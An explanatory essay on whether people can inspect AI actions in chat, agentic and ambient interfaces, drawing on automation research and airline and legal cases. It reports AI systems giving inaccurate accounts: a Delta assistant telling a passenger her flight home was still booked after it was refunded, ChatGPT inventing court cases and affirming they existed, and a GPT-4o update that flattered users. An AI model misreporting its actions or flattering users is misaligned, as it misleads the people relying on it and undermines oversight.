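# Inspecting what AI systems do in chat, agentic and ambient interfaces

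## What it means to inspect an AI system's action

Large language models are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that produce text. Until recently, most people used them only as chatbots, typing a question and reading the answer. Software companies now connect the same models to email accounts, browsers and payment systems, so that the resulting system can buy a ticket as well as describe how to buy one. People usually call such a system an agent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for systems that pursue long-term goals by acting directly in the world with little human intervention.

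Inspectability is the degree to which a given person can find out what an AI system did and check it while a change is still possible. It matters because the person who sets an agent to work usually has to live with the result and answer for it. She pays for the ticket it books, or her name is on the message it sends. Inspectability depends on the person, since an action that is plain to an engineer may be invisible to a customer.

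### Three tests

Someone can inspect an AI system's action if they can get a record of it, they can check that record against what happened, and the record arrives in time. These are working criteria, not an official standard. Airlines provide good examples of all three because several let software change bookings.

Since 2023, American Airlines has used a system called AURA (Automated ReAccommodation) to predict which passengers will miss a connection and move them to another flight before they miss it. *American Airlines AI Gave Away Their Seats*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, quotes an internal memo telling staff that these bookings show "PRNG Update" in one field of the booking record. A gate agent who has read the memo can therefore find a record of the change. The post describes passengers in Miami who reached the gate on time, were told only that the flight was closed,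 and missed a wedding. It could identify AURA only as the most likely explanation. If that is correct, the airline's staff could inspect the system's action because they had access to a record of it, but the passengers it affected could not.

A record can also be wrong. In August 2026 a Delta passenger reported that she had asked the airline's chat assistant to cancel her outbound flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. The assistant replied that the return was still booked. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* compares that reply with the refund confirmation she posted, which listed both flights and refunded all 32,400 miles. The blogger suspects that the assistant's message described what she wanted and that nothing had checked it against the reservation system. This is one passenger's account, but she could check the assistant's message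 only because the airline's refund process had produced a record separate from the chat.

American's system also shows why the timing of an inspection matters. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) describes two passengers whom AURA had moved off connecting flights that were also running late. One of them found out while the change could still be reversed, phoned the airline during a long wait on the tarmac, and got her original booking back. The time for a correction can be short. According to Complex's *Racing to Your Gate?*, the system can release the seat immediately, for instance to a standby passenger, and airport staff often cannot reverse the change. Asking passengers first would have a drawback too. Elliott reports that the airline credits the system with making customers' late arrivals a quarter shorter on average than in 2023, and some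 of that gain presumably comes from moving people early, while later flights still have seats.

### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Inspectability overlaps with older, better-known ideas such as transparency, which means that someone discloses information. A company is being transparent when it publishes which airlines its booking agent searches and what data the agent keeps, but a customer can't learn from that description which fare the agent bought for her last Tuesday.

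Explainability concerns the reasons for an output. An agent might state that it chose the 7 a.m. departure because the passenger has a meeting at noon. That reason can be sensible even if the booking is for the wrong day. The stated reason may also differ from the real one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that explanations constructed after the fact do not always match a model's internal workings and can make people overconfident. Conversely, a passenger can check the date, the airport and the price without knowing why the model produced them.

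Accountability is the hardest concept to distinguish from inspectability. Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from a study of European government, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines it as a social relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor has an "obligation to explain and justify conduct" to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

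Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough without that last element. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is merely volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish anyone and can still secure redress.

On this account, disclosure alone makes nobody accountable. Freedom-of-information laws give a forum material, but someone still has to use it to demand an answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes the same point about software logs, which may serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but are not the procedure itself. Inspection and accountability can also happen at different times, and neither guarantees the other. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, although he allows that people who expect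 questions later will adjust their conduct now. A passenger may inspect a bad booking and catch the mistake in time without anyone ever answering for it. An airline may also have to answer for a bad booking in court long after the trip.

Researchers also disagree about who the actor is when software acts. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to the AI itself and complains that people too often cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) objects that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, and that human-like design encourages users to treat them as if they were. In *No One to Blame* (2026), the actors are the people behind the system, such as developers and users, who may have to answer to a regulator or some other forum. That reading fits the definition better because, although a chatbot can generate an apology,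 sanctions such as a fine or a lost job can only fall on a person or an organisation. It still leaves what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, since one company may have trained the model, another may run the agent, the airline took the booking, and the passenger gave the instruction.

### One cancelled flight, three interfaces

Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's flight the evening before departure, and she needs another one.

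In a chat window, the standard request-and-response interface, a traveler asks for options and the system gives one visible reply to each visible request. The traveler then makes the booking herself. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, in the travel magazine Afar, describes a reporter trying this with Google's AI Mode, which returned a fare and a link in under ten seconds and left the purchase to the reporter.

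In agentic mode, the user makes one request, such as to get her to Denver by noon tomorrow, and the system carries out many steps on its own. The model still only produces text. To get a list of flights, it generates a structured request that names a tool, such as an airline's search service, and fills in the origin, destination and date. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to generate the next step. Each of these operations is called a tool call. Most tool calls, such as searches, change nothing. A call that pays for a ticket is a consequential action, which means that it changes something outside the conversation and is hard or impossible to reverse.

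Even a free rebooking can have consequences. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *What Airline Passengers Need to Know About DOT’s Automatic Refund Rule* (2024), a passenger whose flight the airline cancels can get a refund if she declines the alternatives, but not if she accepts a rebooked flight. Money Talks News' *You May Go Hungry* describes that right as unaffected by the changes to delay reporting due in February 2027. An agent that accepts the airline's offer on her behalf may therefore give up a refund she would have preferred.

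The trace is the stored sequence of steps, tool calls and results. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents an interface for watching agents at work, separates the model's reasoning and other generated text from the tool requests and responses. It helps to keep the two apart when reading a trace. The response from the airline's server is evidence of what the server returned. Displayed reasoning is text the model generated that the interface shows as its thinking, and it may or may not reflect how the action came about.

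Many agents also show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a consequential action before the agent takes it. When Afar's reporter tested Google's Gemini agent, it clicked through dozens of flight-search screens, took 21 minutes to arrive at a $767 fare, stopped for the traveller's details and then asked whether to go ahead. The prompt left the decision with the reporter, but neither the prompt nor watching the agent revealed that the fare was a poor one. The reporter learned that by running a second search with the same requirements in AI Mode, which found a flight for $138 less.

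Afar also describes a worse hypothetical outcome, a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan (LAN) instead of Los Angeles (LAX). The payment would go through and a normal confirmation would arrive. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes whatever checks the product provides.

In ambient mode, nobody requests the particular action. An event or a schedule starts the agent, which works in the background. Here it detects the airline's cancellation email in the passenger's inbox and books a replacement flight while she is asleep. In *Introducing ambient agents*, written for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, Chase (2025) distinguishes ambient agents, which respond to a stream of events, from chatbots, which wait for a human message. He does not think such agents have to run unattended. They can notify the user, ask her a question, or submit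 an action for her review. An agent set up for review would prepare the booking and wait. The table covers the simpler case, in which the agent books the flight without waiting.

| Mode | Before the booking | During the booking | After the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A list of options, with fares and perhaps links | The airline's checkout page, which she fills in herself | The airline's confirmation of a purchase she made |
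| Agentic | Her own request and, in many products, a permission prompt before payment | A progress display or live browser view, if the product has one and she watches it | A summary from the agent, the airline's confirmation and sometimes the trace |
| Ambient | Nothing about this booking, only the standing instructions she gave at set-up | Usually nothing | A notification or the airline's email, whenever she reads it |

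*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the first two rows by saying that a chat bubble conveys a result, while an agentic interface conveys a process. Showing the process is only worthwhile if the user can use what she sees. She might want to know which tools the agent used, with what inputs, and whether she can still undo the outcome. An answer can be awkward to check even when the agent supplies its source. *HANSEL* (2026) describes an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the link may see the page without those settings and have to reconstruct the search before she can verify the answer.

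Not every airline allows what the last two rows of the table describe. On 11 November 2026 United announced a ban on bookings by outside AI agents. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline cited the danger of exposed credentials and unintended purchases. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the new contract also covers assistants that work under the traveller's supervision. United says it will cancel such reservations without notice, so a passenger could hold a genuine confirmation for a seat that the airline intends to take back. Southwest stays closer to the chat row, since customers can search and compare its flights inside ChatGPT but pay on the airline's own site.

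### Who needs to inspect

The passenger is the user, who gives the system its instructions. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to her. An auditor examines the conduct of the user or the operator, perhaps for a regulator or for the operator's management. An affected third party neither asked for the action nor runs the agent, such as a companion on the same reservation whose seat the agent gave up along with the passenger's.

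These people don't all see the same amount of what an agent does. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an agent can generally see everything it produces, including tool calls, while the provider of a single service sees only the part that involves that service. In the flight example, the operator could reconstruct everything the agent did that evening. The airline sees only a purchase, and the companion may see nothing until she tries to check in.

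They also need to know different things. Shi and DiFranzo follow an action through seven stages, from permission to contestation. In their view, users need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change. Operators need to find out while the agent is running if something is going wrong. Auditors need to see later which permissions and which version of the rules applied, and what decisions the operator kept on file. The third party may need to know only about the action that involved her, the authority behind it, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected.

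Giving everyone the full trace would not solve this. It may contain the passenger's card details or private messages, which her companion should not see, and a summary short enough to be safe may leave out the step in dispute. Most people also find traces hard to read, and *HANSEL* observes that most tools for examining them serve developers who are looking for faults. Bovens described a similar difficulty in government as the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and judge it by different criteria.

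In the chat version of the flight example, the passenger has to look at the fare, the date and the airport to buy the ticket. If an agent buys it for her, she no longer has to look, and with an ambient agent she no longer even knows when there is something to look at. The history of these interfaces can be traced through how each change affected the three tests: whether a record remained within reach, whether the person could check it, and whether it still came in time.

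## Automation and software agents before chatbots, 1983 to 2021

Engineers had trouble checking automatic systems' work long before language models existed. In chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, an automatic controller keeps a physical process steady while a human operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that only someone already controlling the process could do the operator's job.

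### Supervising an automatic plant

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, writes that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to automate their work. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support. They generally have to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

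Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that monitoring it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Operators who have spent years monitoring may have lost this skill. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse, because the people supervising the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand and their successors would not have.

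Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

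Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions, a task Bainbridge calls impossible. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than he does and takes more into account, so he can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If they installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should prevail when he and the computer disagree.

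In Bainbridge's account, the operator's instruments give him a record, but he often can't check it or can't do so in time. An automatic controller can even hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when a different method would be technically more efficient. She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice at work.

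Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and not all of them count against automation. In one, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot, although manual control was better for a single simple task. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Her setting also differs from an office. An operator may have only a few seconds to respond to a reactor fault, while a drafted email can wait until tomorrow, and the half-hour limit applies to watching a quiet display rather than reading a document. The loss of skill carries over more easily, since someone who stops writing contracts gets less practice at judging them, just as someone who stops running a boiler does. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012)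 used case studies from three fields to look for places where the ironies persisted three decades later.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested part of the argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision, and examining what happened when it failed. They also varied how much control the operator kept. Low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on, went together with slower decisions after the failure, and the operator's level of control strongly affected how much awareness was lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone who is given a route can look at it without thinking about the roads, as they would have to if they worked it out themselves. Their result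 concerns slow recovery from a failure, which is a different problem from failing to notice an error at all.

If active involvement protects awareness, one remedy is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task. But a later paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes the evidence on how much to automate as thin and "somewhat mixed". Keeping operators partly involved is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that they will be ready when the automation fails.

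### Direct manipulation or delegation

By the 1990s the same issue had reached ordinary computer users. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records debates at two conferences about whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks to it. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which users act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents that learned a user's interests and acted on them while the user did something else.

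Shneiderman argued that people will take responsibility for a decision if they can see what they are doing and feel in control of it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, arranged by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken longer. The chart contained odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that they were young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person might spot on such a chart.

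He also objected to the way people talked about agents. Newspaper articles, he said, often blamed the computer for failures caused by a programmer or an operator. Calling software intelligent and autonomous would encourage that mistake and lead designers to neglect the controls that users need.

Maes replied that nobody could fit the World Wide Web on a screen and operate it with sliders. It changed constantly, most of its users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people with too much to do delegate. She would not repair her own car even with a perfect interface for fixing the engine, because she would rather spend the time on something else. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, sold second-hand goods for its users. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before lowering the price. The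 student did not have to watch the negotiation, because the agent could not sell the CD for less than $9.

This strong case for delegation comes with a condition. Maes said it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing, so she had concentrated on applications where an error, such as recommending a dull web page, does little harm. She also thought users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it, and should take responsibility for it.

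Shneiderman and Maes agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. He praised her principle that an agent should show users the model it has built of them, but complained that he rarely saw anyone follow it. She agreed that agents need good visual interfaces. The debate did not resolve how far people can be held responsible for work they have deliberately stopped watching. Comparing an agent to a car mechanic is only partly useful, because a mechanic can take responsibility for a bad repair, while a complaint about a software agent has to go to its user or maker.

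Several parties can share responsibility for a failure even when the automation is simple, as a mishap at the second debate shows. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the centre of the frame and so on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman discovered that almost all the pictures were useless only when he went through the slides, too late to retake them. He partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera and partly blamed the colleague who had used it, and he thought the manufacturer might deserve a share for not providing better feedback.

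### Systems that sense their surroundings

Other researchers were moving computers off the desk and into rooms and everyday objects. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described an ideal in which people would use computers without thinking about them, much as they read a street sign without thinking about the act of reading. An office that redirected someone's phone calls as she walked from room to room would fit that ideal as long as it worked. If it sent a private call to the wrong room, she would have to think about the system again.

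Bellotti and Edwards, who wrote *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), worked at the same research centre as Weiser. Although they did not argue with him by name, their demands conflict with his ideal, because people have trouble checking a system they have stopped noticing. They wrote about context-aware systems, which use sensors to infer what is going on and act on the inference. Such a system may detect that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not whether she trusts him with her notes.

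Bellotti and Edwards wanted these systems to show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it", because the systems will often misunderstand people. A thermostat does some of this. If a room is hot and the thermostat displays a reasonable setting, the occupant can work out that the air conditioner is faulty. If the thermostat were hidden and she didn't know it existed, she would know only that the room was hot.

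They turned this idea into four design principles:

- The system should tell users what it can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
- It should give feedback, both about what an action will do and about what has already happened.
- It should disclose who is doing what, particularly when people share restricted information.
- It should leave control with the user over actions that affect her, especially when people's interests conflict.

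One of the two researchers had experienced the lack of such feedback herself. PEPYS, a system at the European laboratory EuroPARC, recorded people's activities and made inferences about them that were often wrong. She learned that it had been tracking her movements before she had volunteered to use it. Until she learned this, she had no reason to look for its record of her, let alone correct it.

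They use "accountability" in a narrower sense than the one Bovens took from government. They mean mainly that people who act through a computer should be visible to those they affect, because visibility discourages antisocial behaviour. In an example from Apple, a system played sounds when other people opened shared folders on a user's computer, and some users were disturbed to learn how often strangers did so. A user who wanted an explanation would still have had to find the person who had opened the folder and ask.

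Telling people more also takes up the attention that Weiser hoped to save. Bellotti and Edwards anticipated this complaint and suggested that the user's involvement should depend on how uncertain the system is about what she wants. If the doubt is slight, the system can act, provided she has an effective way to correct it. If the doubt is significant, she should confirm the action first. If the system has no real basis for a guess, it should offer her a choice. They thought Microsoft Word's automatic corrections worked well in the first situation but infuriated people in the other two, because Word acted anyway and was hard to stop.

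### When software should act unasked

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had already put this kind of judgement into a formula in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He wanted to combine the two sides of the Shneiderman and Maes debate. His test system, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's Outlook email program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for her to edit and save.

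Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. She either wants it or does not, and the software either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for her. Horvitz gives no worked numbers, so these are only an illustration:

| | She wants the action | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts | 1 | 0 |
| The software does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

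Doing nothing when she wants an appointment still scores 0.4 because she can make it herself. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Not acting: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.5p

The two are equal when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. The software should act if it estimates a probability above 60 percent that she wants the action, and otherwise leave her alone.

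The same calculation works for any four utilities. The loss is how much worse off she is if the software acts against her wishes than if it does nothing, here 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The gain is how much better off she is if it acts as she wishes than if it does nothing, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If both are positive, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the two, here 0.9 / 1.5.

Horvitz stresses that the threshold changes with circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive, and falls when she is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm.

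An undo button can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose it raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.6, because she can reverse the action with a little effort. The loss falls to 0.3 and the threshold to 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, so the software may now act even when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

That conclusion holds only if she finds out in time to use the button. Suppose she notices half of the unwanted actions before they become irreversible, and the other half are worth 0 as before. The average value of an unwanted action is then 0.3, and the threshold goes back up to one half. The American Airlines passenger could recover her original booking from the tarmac because she happened to discover the change early. A designer who counts the undo button at its full value assumes that every user will discover unwanted actions in time.

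Horvitz's third option is for the software to ask the user. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than doing what the user wanted. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the action. With the original utilities, doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants the action is below 20 percent, asking is best between 20 and 80 percent, and acting is best above 80 percent. If undo raises the value of an unwanted action to 0.6 again, the software should act rather than ask above 50 percent.

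These figures apply only if she reads the question. If she approves it out of habit, as users of later agents often do with permission prompts, the unwanted action can still happen, and she has had to click once more.

LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves or just the two thresholds. They could also run it in a manual mode, which showed a check mark when LookOut would otherwise have acted, and a summary of the intended action when they moved the cursor over the icon. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed a suitable week instead of guessing at an appointment.

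The rule needs an accurate probability, which has to come from elsewhere. Horvitz's team trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and designed it to keep learning from each user's behaviour. The rule also accounts for only the user's interests. An appointment that the user reviews before saving affects few other people, but an invitation sent automatically to ten colleagues could waste everyone's morning and still score well under the rule. A designer could add the colleagues' losses to the calculation, but would have to guess at them.

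In a 2026 lecture, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, presented Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems. Today's ambient agents face the same choice of whether to act, ask or wait, and often more is at stake than a calendar entry.

### Blame for a suggested reply

Email and messaging programs later began to suggest smart replies, short answers that the user can send with a tap. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied how these suggestions affect trust and blame between the people in a conversation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had introduced the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Hohenstein and Jung reversed the roles, with the AI taking blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

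Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication* reports that the study had 113 student participants. Hohenstein explained that when a conversation went wrong, people assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to their human partner.

This is striking because a smart reply is easy to inspect. The sender can read and understand the whole message before it goes out, and she is free to write something else. An operator in one of Bainbridge's plants could reasonably say he had no way of checking the computer. Someone who taps a suggested reply has no such excuse, but others may still blame her somewhat less for the message. The study measured what students thought of each other, though, and an employer or a court might be less forgiving.

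The sender may also lose credit for what she says. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, later reported two studies with 399 participants, who judged the senders of messages in short written scenarios. Senders of thanks and apologies seemed less warm when a label said that AI had helped write the message, but the label made no such difference for boasts or for messages blaming someone else. The researchers attribute this to readers treating an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind.

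## Chat and the user's responsibility for the output, from 2022

Someone who taps a smart reply has read the few words she is sending. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could get several pages of finished text on a subject they knew nothing about. They still chose what to do with it, and companies and courts have generally held them responsible for that choice.

### The case for chat

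A chat user is better placed to check a computer's work than the control-room operators Bainbridge described, who had to judge decisions that the computer was already carrying out. She wrote the request, so she knows what she wanted. She sees the whole reply and can spend an hour on it, ask for a source, or put the same question to someone else. Nothing outside the conversation changes until she sends the text to somebody or acts on the advice. Most chatbots also save the conversation, so she can later show what she asked and what the chatbot replied.

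The user knows what the answer is for, which the provider usually doesn't. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller may come from a novelist or a nurse. The nurse knows that a wrong number could hurt a patient and that she should look it up in a reference book, but the company running the chatbot can only guess how the answer will be used. It makes sense for the user to check the answer because she knows how much depends on it.

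OpenAI's terms require users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and tell them not to rely on it as their only source of facts. Users may not use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Business customers accept a similar duty under OpenAI's *Business terms*, which make them "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

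Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to double-check AI output but give them almost none of the means to do it. Their main concern is agents, but the objection also applies to chat. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it, and a contract that obliges them to evaluate the answer doesn't make them better at evaluating it.

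### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine.

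Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) reconstructs what followed, partly from the chat history Schwartz handed over. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for filing the claim. He then asked for supporting case law, and for more cases. ChatGPT made the cases up and produced only summaries and excerpts of them. Schwartz couldn't find the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get.

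Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar without looking up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. When the judge ordered copies, LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had assembled from invented opinions. Neither lawyer admitted where the cases had come from until late May, almost three months after the first filing.

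Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. He found that both men had acted in bad faith, and said the record would have looked different if they had owned up soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. They also had to write to their client and each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

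Bovens's definition of accountability fits this case closely. Two people had to explain their conduct to a court, which questioned, judged and penalised them. Inspection had failed months earlier, even though Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision.

The chat history was useful evidence, but Schwartz's screenshots did not show when he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The response was that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. In his first affidavit, Schwartz presented the exchange as an assurance that had misled him. Twelve days later, he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth.

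Mata's was the first well-known case of this kind, though not the earliest. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The database includes the case of a Brazilian lawyer whom an electoral court fined in April 2023, two months before Castel's order. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the worldwide total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court documents.

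It is harder to tell whether the problem is still growing. In July, Langham (2026) described a rapid acceleration in US cases, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. In Robert's later figures, the worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models.

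Some of that decline may disappear as he finds older decisions. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, noted that his list had 2,184 cases on 10 October. The list grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, but only 117 of all its cases date from October or later. At least 33 of the additions must therefore date from earlier quarters, so the third-quarter figure will probably rise too.

The database also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people file AI-assisted documents or how many invented cases go unnoticed. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

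Courts have continued to hold the person who files a document responsible for checking it. On 13 November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants before it for two years. UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* reports that she had cited nonexistent decisions and invented paragraphs in real ones. She called these inaccuracies, but the court replied that even a cursory search of its case-law database would have exposed some of them, and that a lawyer who uses AI must still check every reference against an authentic source.

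### A company that had to answer for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and later a ticket back, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

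Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An airline employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", but Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

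Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's written reply against the correct policy before buying a ticket, because the reply linked to the page that stated it. Rivers still saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

This is compatible with *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz and LoDuca presented ChatGPT's text to a judge as their own account of the law, and Air Canada presented its chatbot's text to a customer as an account of its own policy. In both cases, whoever presented the text to someone entitled to rely on it was held responsible for it. Clauses like the one in OpenAI's business terms would likewise leave an airline that bought a chatbot from OpenAI responsible for how it used the output.

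The Canadian decision is a limited guide to later chatbots. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot with prominent warnings is also in a stronger legal position than an airline describing its own fares. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over a false accusation of embezzlement that ChatGPT had generated about him in a conversation with a journalist. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings and soon established that the accusation was untrue. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact.

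### What the transcript leaves out

The chat histories in these disputes showed what the person typed and what the chatbot produced. A chatbot's answer also depends on material that the user may never see. For example, the operator usually gives the model system instructions about how to behave before the conversation starts. Products differ in how much of this material they disclose, and some let users read what the system remembers about them or go back to earlier versions of a reply. The table describes an ordinary saved conversation without any of this additional material.

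| Missing from the transcript | Why it matters | Tests affected |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | They can steer an answer or exclude a subject without the user's knowledge | The record |
| Memory, which carries details over from earlier conversations | Another person who asks the same question may get a different answer | The record, and checking by anyone who repeats the question |
| Retrieved text, which the software finds and passes to the model | A link may lead to a page that has since changed, or that the model received only in part | Checking |
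| Model version | Someone who repeats the question may be testing a different model, and the provider may have withdrawn the old one | Checking and time |
| Discarded replies, which the user replaced by asking again or editing her question | Other people see the answer she preferred and none that contradicted it | The record and checking |

System instructions can strongly affect a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system instructions and then started publishing them. Only xAI could find out why the answers were strange, since even a complete transcript would have shown a user only that they were.

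A provider can also change the model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Someone who took bad advice from it that week might have received a sensible answer to the same question a month later, leaving her with an accurate transcript of a problem she could no longer reproduce.

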